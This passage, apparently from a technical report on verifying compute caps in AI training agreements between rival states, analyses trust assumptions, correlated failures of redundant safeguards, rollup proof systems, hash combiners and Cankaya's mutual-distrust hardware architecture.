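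Attestation does not close this gap, because a report on one virtual machine does not cover anything else the hardware is running. Gloria Z suggests comparing the declared work with a data centre's power use and network traffic. V could also send a chip a surprise calculation that needs the declared model's weights, with a deadline too short for the chip to load them from elsewhere. If P had filled the memory with something else, the answer would arrive late.

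Measuring activity inside the chip would give V more direct evidence for soundness, but it can expose P's secrets. Processors have counters that record how many operations of each type they perform. Gloria Z notes that the CounterSEVeillance attack used such counters to infer secrets from protected virtual machines.

None of these measurements can find a cluster that P never declared. Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem in Iraq before 1991. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspected the country's declared nuclear material while Iraq pursued a secret enrichment programme, partly at a complex that inspectors visited. The agency could check the declared material accurately and still miss the programme. Member states later agreed on a model protocol that gave inspectors more access to look for undeclared activity.

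Gloria Z expects AI to be harder to verify than nuclear programmes, because training a model does not necessarily require rare, detectable radioactive material and anyone who has the model can copy it. Chips may be the closest equivalent to nuclear material, but V would need reliable records of where every chip went. A11 therefore remains a separate entry in the ledger, however many instruments V installs in the declared building.

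### Why separate layers fail together

Teams that share no code can still make the same mistake. Hess and colleagues found that Meta hashed the contents of a group of files without their names. An insider could rename the files while keeping their order, making the system use one file in place of another without changing the hash. Anderson and colleagues found a similar ambiguity at Google, which computed one hash from three settings joined by spaces. If a setting can contain spaces, "alice bob" followed by "charlie" gives the same text as "alice" followed by "bob charlie". In both cases, different inputs could produce the same hash without anyone finding a collision in the hash function. The reviewers considered the direct risk low. P's opening commitment avoids this mistake because every part it joins is a hash of fixed length.

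In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran all of them on one million random tests. The programs were generally reliable, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as independence would predict, and eight failed together on two of those tests.

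Algirdas Avižienis and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, had developed the method of running several versions side by side. They disputed the result, arguing that the experiment had not followed their strict rules for specifying the program and managing the teams. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had never claimed that multiple versions were useless. In their data, groups of three programs that decided by majority vote failed about 19 times less often than the average single program. A backup can therefore help a great deal, but V can't calculate the benefit by multiplying the failure rates.

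A model that Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published in 1985 explains why. Some inputs are harder than others, and teams working separately tend to struggle with the same ones. Let $\theta$ be the chance that a randomly chosen team's program fails on a given input. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that two programs both fail is

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term on the right is the joint failure rate for independent failures, and the variance adds to it whenever difficulty varies. Suppose each program fails 10 percent of the time on the hardest 1 percent of inputs and never on the rest, so that it fails once in 1,000 inputs overall. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together once in a million inputs, but the real rate is once in 10,000.

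V's layers do different jobs, so they may share fewer mistakes than the 27 versions of one program in Knight and Leveson's experiment. But P chooses its inputs, whereas Knight and Leveson chose their tests at random, so P can search for a case that defeats both safeguards, however rare it is.

### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers often estimate shared failures with the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming introduced for nuclear reactors in the 1970s. It assumes that a fraction $\beta$ of each component's failures come from causes that disable all the components together. If each of two components fails with probability $p$, the chance that both fail is

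$$P_{\text{both}} = \beta p + \big[(1-\beta)p\big]^2.$$

Suppose V's two hardware witnesses each have a 1 percent chance of being compromised. If their failures are independent, both fail with probability $0.01^2 = 10^{-4}$. If a tenth of the failures are shared,

$$P_{\text{both}} = 0.1 \times 0.01 + 0.009^2 = 0.001081,$$

or about $1.1 \times 10^{-3}$. The shared cause makes the joint failure 11 times more likely and accounts for over 90 percent of it. V could try to improve the arrangement in several ways:

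| Arrangement | Independent failures | A tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| Two devices, 1% each | $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| Three devices, 1% each | $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| Two devices, 0.5% each | $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $5.2 \times 10^{-4}$ |

A third device makes almost no difference to V's safety when the failures share a cause, because the same event disables all three, though it would make V a hundred times safer if failures were independent. V would do better to remove that cause, for example by replacing a shared chip or signature library. Even a small overlap matters, because the shared-cause term is larger than the independent term once $\beta$ exceeds about 1 percent.

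Shared causes of failure are harmful only where V relies on a backup. If a claim needs both of two tools, V can't rely on it when either fails. The chance that at least one fails is 1.99 percent if failures are independent and 1.89 percent if a tenth of them have a shared cause, because the failures then overlap more. The model therefore matters most for the second witness, the group of beacon operators and any other line where V's formula contains an "or".

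The weak part of the calculation is $\beta$. Nuclear engineers can estimate it from records of pumps and valves that failed together. V has no comparable record of states attacking verification equipment, so the value of a tenth is only illustrative. The model is still useful for comparing arrangements.

### AI systems that search for flaws

An AI system that finds software flaws could connect layers that have nothing else in common. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that P has a tool much better than anything V's testers have. With it, P has a 10 percent chance of finding a usable flaw in any given layer, and without it P finds none. Each layer then fails with probability 1 percent, but two layers fail together with probability

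$$0.1 \times 0.1^2 = 10^{-3}.$$

This is ten times the figure for independent failures, although the layers share no code, supplier or staff. They all face the same attacker, whose abilities improved against every layer at once.

Recent discoveries make this plausible. In January 2026 the OpenSSL project fixed twelve vulnerabilities in its widely used cryptographic library, and the security firm AISLE reported that its AI system had found all of them. OpenSSL rated most of them low severity. An AI auditing tool also found the critical bug in OpenVM's pairing library that Chaliasos and Pham described the same year. AI tools can therefore already find flaws in at least two kinds of component that V relies on, cryptographic libraries and proof systems. These cases don't show that one tool has broken every layer of a single stack.

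The effect would also be uneven. A better search tool would most directly threaten A2, A6 and A10, which all depend on code. It wouldn't help P lay an unmonitored cable or build an undeclared cluster. It could indirectly undermine institutional assumptions if P used a software flaw to steal a signing key from a chip maker or a beacon operator.

V can run the same tools, and may benefit more than P if it searches first and fixes what it finds. How much V benefits depends on how quickly it can change each layer. A flaw in a proof system may take only days to repair, while one in a processor's memory encryption may force V to replace the hardware.

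Repairs may also come too late for work that V has already accepted. If someone finds a missing constraint halfway through the run, V will want new proofs for the steps it has already checked, but P can produce them only if it still has the data for those steps. In the variant that audits one window at a time, P deletes each window's data after the check, so nobody could redo the proofs and V would have to decide whether to rely on the old ones.

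AI tools could also make V's backups less independent. The evidence for A10 is a second checking program by another team. If both teams used the same AI model to write or review their code, they might miss the same error, much as the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. V should record which tools each team used. When a much stronger tool appears, V should also review every line that depends on code, even if its expiry date is months away.

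## When can one layer's assumptions replace another's?

If V decides that a line in its ledger is too weak to rely on, it can rearrange its assumptions in three ways. In a replacement, V stops relying on one assumption and relies on another, for instance by refusing attestations from a commercial card and installing its own device. In a redundant design, V accepts a claim only if two independent checks of the same statement both pass, so P has to defeat both. In a chain, one tool's output becomes another tool's input, and V needs both tools to work. If $A$ and $B$ are the assumptions behind the two tools, V ends up needing

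$$B \ \text{(replacement)}, \qquad A \vee B \ \text{(redundancy)}, \qquad A \wedge B \ \text{(chaining)}.$$

Redundant designs and chains are easy to confuse because both contain two tools. To tell them apart, V can suppose that P fully controls one tool and ask whether the other would still expose a false claim. In a redundant design, the other tool would expose it, whichever one P controls.

### Why a TEE plus a proof is often a chain

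The running example combines attested hardware with cryptographic proofs, but the two are not redundant, because the zkVM relies on the hashes that the network cards report. If P can forge a card's signature, the zkVM will correctly prove that made-up values match made-up hashes. If the zkVM's circuit is missing a constraint, network cards that work correctly won't reveal the false arithmetic.

Chains are still useful, because a small trusted component can check a large untrusted one. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu et al., 2026) describes such a system for differential privacy, a training method that adds random noise so that no single person's record has much effect on the model. The noise makes the model worse, so a company might falsely claim to add it. In this design, a TEE on the server's main processor holds the model and generates the noise. Ordinary AI chips do the heavy computation,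 and the TEE recomputes a random sample of it. The design added 4.4 to 14.9 percent to the training time of language models, whereas training entirely inside the processor's TEE took 8 to 9 times as long.

The design replaces one assumption. V would no longer need AI chips with their own TEEs, but would have to accept some sampling error. The processor's TEE is still a single point of failure, because a company that extracted its keys could forge every result.

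The replacement also creates a new way to cheat. AI chips and processors round differently, so the TEE has to tolerate small differences, and someone who controls the chip can hide changes within that tolerance. Ge and colleagues limit this by keeping a running total of the differences on checked steps. They also tested attacks that forge a few steps completely. With fewer than 50 forged steps, these attacks brought little or no benefit, though Ge and colleagues don't claim this for every possible attack.

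V can't assume the same about a compute cap. Ge and colleagues keep the weights in a TEE, and their method limits how much one step can change the weights. But in the running example, P's machines hold the weights, so P can use a single false step to substitute a model it trained elsewhere.

### Two checks on the same block

Blockchain rollups provide the best record of redundancy in practice. A rollup is a separate blockchain that processes transactions cheaply and reports the results to Ethereum, which holds the users' deposits. If Ethereum accepts a false result, a thief can withdraw other people's money. Some rollups therefore have several systems each check that the transactions lead to the reported result.

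Taiko's *Proving System* describes "proof diversity" as the rollup's core idea. Two of Taiko's four verifiers run inside Intel's SGX, using different programs to process the transactions, and the other two are the zkVMs SP1 and RISC Zero. According to L2BEAT, in March 2026 a block needed approval from two of the four, including a particular SGX verifier. The two SGX verifiers could therefore approve a block by themselves. Their different programs protected users from a bug in either one, but someone with a stolen Intel key could sign for both verifiers and get a block approved without either zkVM.

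By August, L2BEAT was reporting that at least one of the two proofs must come from a zkVM. An attacker now has to defeat two of three systems: SGX, SP1 and RISC Zero. The second system matters because zkVMs also fail. In June 2025, SP1's verifier needed a patch for a critical flaw in Plonky3, a proof library it depends on.

Base, a rollup that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase incubated, began using two kinds of proof in May 2026, according to The Defiant's *Base Launches Azul Upgrade, Takes Step Toward Stage 2 Decentralization*. If a TEE and a zero-knowledge proof both support a result, it becomes final in one day. Either proof alone can make a result final after seven days, a wait that Base later shortened to five. During the wait, anyone can overrule a false result from the TEE by producing a zero-knowledge proof.

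Only the one-day path requires both proofs. On the slower path, Base has in effect replaced the second proof with a waiting period and the assumption that someone will notice a false result and disprove it in time. An attacker with a stolen TEE key would therefore choose the slower path. The replacement works because the money cannot move until the wait is over. V could similarly delay permission to deploy a model, but this would not prevent the training, which has already happened.

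A backup that people use only in emergencies can also be broken without anyone noticing. The Immunefi bug report *Hardcoded 10-block ZK witness interval makes 30-block challenge proofs unverifiable* claims this happened at Base. The software for disputing false results used a checkpoint every 10 blocks, while the contract on Ethereum required one every 30. If the report is right, the official software would have kept producing proofs that the contract rejected, and a false result could have outlasted the waiting period. V should run its backup checks routinely, on honest claims as well as false ones.

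### Two out of three

Requiring two checks makes it more likely that a fault will block an honest claim. Suppose each check independently has a 1 percent chance of accepting a false claim and a 1 percent chance of blocking an honest one. Requiring a claim to pass both checks accepts 0.01 percent of false claims but blocks about 2 percent of honest ones. Requiring it to pass any two of three checks makes both rates about 0.03 percent.

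Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin recommended such a scheme in *A simple L2 security and finalization roadmap* (2025). He considered four candidates: zero-knowledge proofs, TEEs, a security council of trusted people, and an optimistic system, which accepts a result after a delay unless someone proves it wrong. Let $z$, $t$, $c$ and $o$ be the number of places that each gets among the three. His requirements were

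$$z+t \ge 2, \qquad t+c < 2, \qquad z < 2, \qquad z+t+c+o=3.$$

The first condition allows quick decisions, since the council and the optimistic system are slow. The second stops TEEs and the council from deciding anything without a purely technical system. The third avoids relying on two zero-knowledge systems. The only combination that meets all three conditions is one zero-knowledge system, one TEE and one optimistic system.

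Buterin included the third requirement because the zero-knowledge systems might share faulty code, and because an attacker who finds a bug in one can keep it secret until they find a bug in the other. State P could also collect flaws over many years, so V should consider how long both of its checks have gone unchanged.

### When people should be able to overrule a proof

A security council is a different kind of backup because its members can overrule correct proofs as well as faulty ones. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* grades rollups by how much power such people have. At Stage 0, a few people or organisations are in full control. At Stage 1, unless there is a bug, an attacker must compromise at least 75 percent of the council to falsify or permanently block a withdrawal. At Stage 2, the council may act only on errors that the blockchain itself can detect, such as two valid proofs that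 contradict each other.

L2BEAT warns that these stages measure decentralisation, not security, and that a team could easily launch an unsafe Stage 2 rollup. In *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (2025), Buterin calculated which stage is safest for a given chance $p$ that the proof system fails. He assumed that each council member independently has a 10 percent chance of being compromised or unavailable. At Stage 0, four of seven members control the result. At Stage 1, six of eight can overrule the proof, so a rollup fails if the proof is wrong and at least three members can't or won't correct it, or if at least six members are bad:

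$$P_0 \approx 0.0027, \qquad P_1 \approx 0.038\,p + 0.000023, \qquad P_2 = p.$$

| Chance that the proof system fails | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.27%** | 0.38% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.27% | **0.040%** | 1% |
| 0.001% | 0.27% | 0.0024% | **0.001%** |

Stage 1 becomes safer than Stage 0 once $p$ falls below about 7 percent, and Stage 2 becomes the safest once $p$ falls below about one in 41,000. Buterin acknowledges that the council members are not really independent, since someone could coerce or hack them all in the same way. If there were a 1 percent chance of losing the whole council at once, Stage 2 would instead become safer than Stage 1 once $p$ fell below about one in 96.

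P and V could give a panel of experts the power to overrule their automated checks. The calculation suggests that this would help while zkVMs are immature but become a liability later, and that this would happen sooner if one government could pressure the whole panel. Buterin also suggests letting any member delay a withdrawal by a week or two, which gives the others time to act without letting one person decide the result.

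### A second zkVM for the running example

V could apply the same idea to A6 by asking P to prove each sampled step in two zkVMs from separate teams. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the proofs for a routine audit would cost about $326,000, or 0.33 percent of a $100 million training budget. A second set might cost about the same if the other zkVM were as efficient as the first.

This would make A6 redundant but leave most of the ledger unchanged, because both zkVMs would read the same hashes from the cards, open the same Merkle roots and follow the same description of how the chips round numbers. An error in that description could affect both.

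V would also learn less from a disagreement than a rollup's users do. A rollup's transactions are public, so anyone can recompute the right answer and see which system is faulty. But V can't rerun P's training step without seeing P's secrets.

### Combining hash functions

Cryptographers use the term robust combiner for a construction that remains secure if at least one of its components does. For hash functions, the simplest is to publish both hashes side by side:

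$$C(x) = H_1(x) \,\|\, H_2(x).$$

Two inputs with the same $C$ must have the same $H_1$ and the same $H_2$, so P would have to find a single pair of inputs that collides under both functions. Feeding one hash into the other, as in $H_1(H_2(x))$, does not give this protection, because any two inputs that collide under $H_2$ also have the same final result, however strong $H_1$ is. XORing the hashes, as in $H_1(x) \oplus H_2(x)$, also fails in general, because two inputs can have the same XOR even when they differ under both hashes.

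The side-by-side combiner outputs 512 bits when it joins two 256-bit hashes, but Antoine Joux showed in 2004 that it can be far weaker than a single good 512-bit hash. If one of the functions processes its input block by block, as SHA-256 does, an attacker needs about $2^{135}$ operations to find a collision in both, rather than $2^{256}$. The combiner protects V if one function fails but adds little strength if neither does. Dan Boneh and Xavier Boyen in 2006, and Krzysztof Pietrzak in 2007, showed that the usual black-box methods can't produce a combiner with a much shorter output.

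Like a second hardware witness, the combiner also adds a confidentiality risk, because V can test guesses about P's data if either hash allows it.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design does not combine its two hash functions, SHA-256 and Poseidon, in this way. Values that never leave a server have only a Poseidon hash, so a Poseidon collision would be enough to falsify them. P could publish SHA-256 roots for those values as well. Checking SHA-256 inside a proof takes about 100 times as much work, but Merkle paths account for under 0.1 percent of the proving work, according to the preprint. The change would therefore add less than 10 percent to the proving work, plus the work of hashing everything twice during training. This may be justified because Poseidon is so new.

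### Three trades in the training design

The same preprint describes several upgrades, each of which changes V's ledger.

The paper describes two ways to observe network traffic. The running example uses the easier one, attested network cards, which could run on existing clusters. The other is a physical tap, a passive device that V installs on each link. With a tap, V doesn't have to trust the card maker's certificates (A1) or the card's protected memory (A2). However, the tap sits in P's building for months, so V has to trust that P's technicians haven't tampered with it. P has to trust that V's device reports only hashes and doesn't copy the traffic. A3 is still needed, because a cable could bypass the tap too.

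Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that any regime meant to withstand well-resourced adversaries will need taps throughout. That would include an agreement with State P, so for V the cards are a temporary measure. The cards may also be too slow for the traffic. The design target for a tap is 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second, while NVIDIA's BlueField-3 card can hash about 10 gigabytes per second. But building an open, formally verified tap that works at the target speed is still an unsolved problem. Either device also needs an agreed way to match the bytes on the wire to the values in P's log, and the communication software that clusters use has no stable public format for this.

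A second upgrade is to prove every step instead of a sample. Each proof would confirm the one before it, so a single final proof would cover the whole run. This would remove the step-sampling error. It would also catch P swapping in weights from a hidden cluster, since every set of weights would have to follow from the last. The preprint also mentions having P prove that the starting weights came from a declared random process. With both upgrades, V would rely much less on A11, though P could still use hidden machines to prepare the training data.

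In return, V would have to trust the circuit that checks earlier proofs, along with further commitments. A8 and A9 would still be needed, because the proofs would still sample entries within each step. Proving one step takes about seven hours on 1,024 chips and costs about $14,000. For the 100,000-step run that the preprint costs, the total is $1.4 billion, or 14 times the training budget. Availability would also fall, because any one of the run's silent hardware errors could block an honest P.

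The third upgrade puts the tap's hashing key in a TEE. V must never learn this key, which is awkward if V owns the tap. The TEE would let P check what the tap's software does with the key, but P would then have to trust the TEE's maker and trust that the TEE resists physical attacks and leaks. V may have to trust both as well, if it uses the TEE's attestation to confirm that the hashes came from the tap. The tap had removed A1 and A2 from the ledger, and the TEE adds them back for a different manufacturer.

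| Trade | What leaves the ledger | What enters it | What stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| V's tap instead of an attested card | A1 and A2 | Nobody has tampered with the tap; it sends V only hashes | A3 |
| Every step instead of a sample | Much of A11, if P also proves the starting weights | The circuit that checks earlier proofs is correct | A4 to A10 |
| A TEE for the tap's key | P's trust in V's handling of the key | A1 and A2 for the TEE; no leaks through timing or power use | A3 and A11 |

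### Half a million times, or 2 to 10 percent?

Overhead is usually the reason for choosing one of these arrangements over another, and the published estimates seem to conflict. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Baker and colleagues estimate that zero-knowledge proofs of training have an overhead of roughly $5 \times 10^5$ times the training itself. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' own estimate is 2 to 10 percent.

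The smaller figure counts only P's extra work during training. Forcing chips to add numbers in a fixed order accounts for 1.6 to 8.2 percent and hashing for 0.5 to 1.5 percent. The 0.33 percent for proofs is separate.

Much of the difference comes from checking less. A full check of one step would take about $5.5 \times 10^{18}$ constraints, while the sampled check takes $2.6 \times 10^{13}$, and the audit fully checks only a few steps. Sampling is safe only if P can't predict the sample, so to check less, V has to assume A8 and A9 and accept a larger error probability.

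The 2 to 10 percent figure is also an estimate, not a measurement of a working system. The figures for fixed-order arithmetic come from a test on only eight chips. Frontier runs often also split each layer across several chips, and the existing settings that make this repeatable reduce communication bandwidth by 64 to 89 percent. The preprint proposes custom software to avoid most of that loss.

A more basic uncertainty is whether zero-knowledge proofs can cover backpropagation, the part of training that works backwards through the model to find how each weight should change. When the preprint appeared in June 2026, nobody had produced such a proof for a full language model in the chips' own arithmetic. The first goal is to do so for a model with a million parameters, about 400,000 times smaller than the 405-billion-parameter model in the cost estimates. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call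 this their highest-risk milestone and say failure would mean redesigning the protocol.

Ge and colleagues report a similar overhead, 4.4 to 14.9 percent, but theirs comes from experiments with a system they built. They put the overhead of existing zero-knowledge proofs for private training at over 1,000 times, even for models of only 10 million parameters. For now, a verifier who doesn't want to trust a processor's maker has to rely on a forecast of the overhead rather than a measurement.

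### Evidence that expires

V may need its evidence for many years, and the assumptions behind that evidence can fail during that time. Soundness generally requires an assumption to hold only until V has checked the evidence and recorded the time of the check.

Suppose a thief steals the card maker's key in March 2028. V can still trust an attestation it logged in 2026, because the thief could not have forged it then, but it cannot trust one it first sees in April 2028, because the thief could have forged it with an earlier date. V should therefore log every attestation on arrival. If V doesn't know when the key was stolen, it has to assume the earliest plausible date.

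A date is less helpful when a newly discovered weakness existed all along. If a researcher finds a missing constraint in 2028, P may have known about it in 2026, so V needs new proofs. Attacks on hash functions raise the same doubt. The makers of the Flame spyware forged a Microsoft certificate using a then-unpublished variant of the MD5 collision attack.

If V is confident that P had no such secret method, old Merkle roots can remain trustworthy after the first collisions are found. To change what an old root commits to, P needs a second input with the same hash as data it has already hashed, which is much harder to find than any two inputs with the same hash. MD5 collisions have been easy to find for two decades, but nobody has published a practical way to find such a second input for MD5.

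| Event | Evidence that still counts | What V must arrange beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the card maker's key | Attestations that V logged before the theft | Logging on arrival |
| Hash collisions become practical | Roots from before P could have found any | New hashes of the data with a stronger function |
| Someone finds a missing constraint | None from that circuit, if P may have known | Storage of P's data, so that P can prove the steps again |
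| A large quantum computer arrives | Signatures and Groth16 proofs with a reliable earlier date; STARKs | Timestamps that do not rely on elliptic curves |

A quantum computer could also defeat several backups at once. Taiko's two zkVMs both wrap their proofs in Groth16, according to the unsigned watchlist LayerQu, so the same machine could forge both. A 2024 NIST draft plan would disallow elliptic-curve signatures after 2035. Proofs that V checked before such a machine existed would still be sound, but a third state shown a copy in 2040 would need evidence of when the proof was made.

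Timestamps can expire too, since most rely on signatures and hashes. The standard remedy is to add a new timestamp over the old one before the old method fails, and the IETF published a format for this in 2007. If only the signature is weakening, V can renew the timestamp without P's help. If the hash function is weakening, someone has to hash the original data again, which P can't do for a window whose data it has deleted.

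Confidentiality assumptions have to last longer, because P needs them for as long as its secrets are valuable. If V keeps the tap's published hashes and learns the key in 2035, it can then test guesses about P's traffic from 2026. P could prevent this by destroying every copy of the key when the audit ends. But P could not then repeat the zkVM proofs if someone later found a missing constraint, because the zkVM needs the key to compare P's traffic with the tap's hashes.

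## What if the two sides trust different things?

V needs soundness to hold under its own beliefs about factories, staff and foreign governments, while P needs confidentiality to hold under P's beliefs about them. A fact that reassures one state can alarm the other. If the network cards come from a company in a country allied with V, V has little reason to fear that the company will help P forge attestations, but P may fear that it will help V read P's traffic.

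### A ledger with two columns

Each state therefore needs its own column in the ledger:

| Part of the stack | What V must believe | What P must believe |
|---|---|---|
| Network cards | The maker certifies only genuine cards, nobody alters them, and no cable bypasses them (A1–A3) | The maker has not given V the key that hashes P's traffic, and the cards send out only hashes |
| Proofs | The zkVM accepts only the declared arithmetic (A5, A6) | The proofs reveal nothing about the weights or data |
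| Log | Everyone sees the same log (A4, A7) | V cannot work out P's data from the hashes |
| Beacon | Nobody gives P the value early (A8, A9) | Nobody halts the beacon during the run |
| V's software | It accepts only valid proofs (A10) | V will not reject a valid proof and accuse P |
| Inspectors | They would find an unmonitored cable or a hidden cluster (A3, A11) | They will not steal secrets or plant devices |

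The two states can reach an agreement only if

$$\Pr\nolimits_V(\text{soundness fails}) \le s \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr\nolimits_P(\text{confidentiality fails}) \le c,$$

where the subscript shows whose judgement counts, and $s$ and $c$ are the risks that V and P will tolerate.

Suppose maker X is in a country allied with V and maker Y is in P's country. V thinks there is a 1 percent chance that X would help P cheat and a 30 percent chance that Y would. P thinks there is a 30 percent chance that X would help V spy and a 1 percent chance that Y would. If neither state accepts a risk above 5 percent, they cannot agree on either maker. Averaging their estimates gives 15.5 percent for each maker, which neither state believes.

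Installing both makers' cards and requiring their hashes to match would reduce V's estimate to at most 1 percent, but P's would still be at least 30 percent, because either card could leak. P also needs a way to stop a device from leaking even if its maker is hostile.

### Each side brings its own devices

In a working draft published to invite corrections, Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, proposes an architecture in which P and V never have to trust the same digital component. Each relies on small devices it makes itself, and the only parts both must trust are simple physical ones, such as glass fibres, one-way optical links and enclosures.

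He recommends that researchers largely stop trying to build complex chips that rival states can both trust. He cites researchers who hid a backdoor by changing only the chemical doping of a chip's silicon, a change that is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades on mutually trusted electronics and, he says, succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A fibre splitter, by contrast, can be just two glass fibres fused together, which inspectors can check with a microscope.

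In the running example, his design would check a sampled training step as follows:

1. V's network tap hashes P's traffic. It sends no timestamps, because V could hide stolen data in their last digits.
2. The hashes pass through a gateway that P owns. The gateway converts the light into an electrical signal and back, which removes anything V's device hid in the light. It can also change the timing of the signal, which could carry a message too. A splitter returns a copy to V's device, so V can tell if P altered a hash. P recomputes every hash from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
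3. V chooses which hashes to check and sends its choice over a one-way link.
4. P enters the data behind those hashes into an isolated room in its own data centre. The room contains three small clusters, and P, V and a third party each trust a different one.
5. Each cluster reruns the step and compares the result with P's claim. Fast commercial chips can do the rerun, because a small trusted device gives them the inputs but withholds the claimed result. A compromised chip therefore cannot pass by copying the answer.
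6. A verdict leaves the room only if all three clusters produce the same one.

Let $D_V$ and $D_P$ mean that each state's own devices work, and $M$ that the physical arrangement is intact. Leaving aside the assumptions about hashing and hidden clusters, the two guarantees need

$$\text{soundness: } D_V \wedge M, \qquad \text{confidentiality: } D_P \wedge M.$$

V no longer has to assume anything about P's devices to rely on soundness, and P keeps confidentiality even if there is a hostile tap in its building. $M$ is the only term on both sides' lists of trust assumptions.

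### Assumptions that move to people and buildings

Compared with the original stack of attested cards and zkVM proofs, the architecture changes most of the ledger:

| Ledger line | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| A1, A2 (card maker, card memory) | V relies on its own tap, and guards must prevent tampering |
| A3 (no bypass) | Stays, and now covers radio, sound and power lines as well as cables |
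| A4 (hash collisions) | Stays |
| A5, A6 (proof system) | V relies on its own cluster to rerun the step |
| A7 (log witnesses) | V keeps its own copy of the hashes and needs witnesses only to convince other states |
| A8, A9 (beacon and timing) | V chooses the sample after receiving the hashes |
| A10 (V's software) | Moves to V's devices inside P's building |
| A11 (hidden clusters) | Stays |

Cankaya states that physical security is a prerequisite. His plan requires continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, the tap's cables, everyone who enters, and the devices they touch. Inspectors also examine random samples of the optical parts. V could try to compromise the inspectors, so Cankaya suggests that P require inspection teams whose members come from diverse backgrounds and watch each other. He has not yet worked out how to install the devices securely or supply them with power.

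The two states also need different levels of protection against secret channels. Cankaya would accept channels that carry less than a few kilobits per second when the goal is to prevent hidden training. At one kilobit per second, P would need about 205 years to smuggle out the 405-billion-parameter model's 810 gigabytes of weights. But V's devices in the isolated room handle P's secrets directly, and V could steal a 256-bit encryption key at that rate in about a quarter of a second. The room therefore needs much stricter protection, which is feasible because it may hold only three server racks.

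The design is harder to apply to training. Cankaya's default taps sit at the edge of a group of servers, where they capture incoming data and outgoing results. For a training run, that group might have to be the whole cluster, and the taps would miss the traffic between servers that links one step to the next. Taps on the internal links would capture it but would have to handle far more data. The clusters that rerun the work must also reproduce the original chips' rounding exactly. Cankaya has demonstrated this for a 4-billion-parameter model, but only when running the model, not training it.

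A more basic objection is that many states cannot make their own chips. Under Cankaya's rules, V treats any chip as untrusted unless V's own country fabricated and assembled it. Even a simple tap needs a sophisticated signal processor to turn light into bits. He says securing the supply chain for such a processor takes years, but he aims to deploy the system within weeks or months. As a partial solution, he proposes building each tap from several minimal devices with separate supply chains.

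### Suppliers the verifier trusts

Baker and colleagues suggest a less demanding option for V: buying from suppliers it trusts, with the US Defense Department's Trusted Foundry Program as a possible model. V could also run the same computation on devices from several suppliers and compare the results. They claim only that this would expose backdoors that do not act in a coordinated way, since an attacker who had compromised every supplier could make all the devices give the same wrong answer.

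They also describe a "trusted cluster" that divides responsibility much as Cankaya's isolated room does. V supplies, guards and operates the computers, while P controls what leaves the room. P can limit the amount of outgoing information and, if it knows which tests V will run, can also check some of the content. But P has no computer in the room to recompute the answer, so it has less protection against V hiding stolen data in a plausible result.

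For devices installed next to P's chips, Baker and colleagues would have both states vet a shared open design, oversee its manufacture, and take apart a random sample. Both states then have to believe that inspection would reveal a malicious change in the silicon, an assumption Cankaya tries to avoid, but neither needs its own version of each device.

A third party could also act as the verifier. P might find it easier to believe that a neutral organisation won't steal its secrets, but Baker and colleagues warn that such an organisation would take longer to set up and would lack a major state's intelligence services. V would therefore have less evidence for A11.

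### Either side can block a result

Cankaya's design achieves soundness and confidentiality at the expense of availability. With only two clusters in the room, a verdict would need

$$D_V \wedge D_P \wedge M,$$

and the third party's cluster adds another condition. If each of three clusters wrongly disagrees once in 1,000 checks, an audit of 1,000 steps has a 95 percent chance of at least one blocked result.

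Either state can also block a result deliberately. P could make its cluster disagree whenever the others find a violation. If the agreement treated every disagreement as P's fault, V could frame P by making its own cluster disagree. In Cankaya's design, a disagreement therefore triggers an investigation.

Accepting any two matching verdicts out of three would remove each state's veto. But P and the third party could then approve a false claim, or V and the third party could release P's secrets. Both states would therefore have to add the third party to their trust assumptions.

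A blocked result can leak information too. Cankaya notes that a deliberate fault can give V one bit, because V's device can decide whether to fail according to something it has seen. He would agree on a maximum number of faults in advance. That number has to be very low, because V also learns *which* checks failed. Ten failures among 1,000 checks can occur in

$$\binom{1000}{10} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{23}$$

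ways, enough to encode about 78 bits. Releasing one verdict for the whole batch would reduce the leak to about one bit, but V would no longer know which step to investigate.

### Who might conspire with whom

The third party's usefulness depends on who might control it. Cryptographers describe this with an adversary structure, a list of every group of participants that could cheat together without breaking the protocol's security. *General adversaries in unconditional multi party computation* credits Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer with applying this idea to joint computation. Their paper *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation* considers participants who want to compute something together but distrust each other and have no outsider they all trust.

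According to *Span Programs and General Secure Multi-Party Computation*, secure computation is possible under cryptographic assumptions as long as no two groups on the list together include everyone. Without cryptographic assumptions, no three groups may do so, a result that Hirt and Maurer had already proved. With N for a neutral state, the cryptographic condition gives:

| Participants | Groups that may cheat together | Do two groups include everyone? |
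|---|---|---|
| P, V | {P}, {V} | Yes |
| P, V, N | {P}, {V}, {N} | No |
| P, V, N, if P can pressure N | {P, N}, {V} | Yes |
| P, V, N1, N2, if each rival can pressure one | {P, N1}, {V, N2} | Yes |
| The same four and N3 | {P, N1}, {V, N2}, {N3} | No |

Two "neutral" states therefore add nothing if each leans towards a different rival. "Secure" here includes a guarantee that honest participants get their result. P and V can still compute privately without any neutral state if they accept that either can stop the protocol, just as either can spoil a two-party coin toss.

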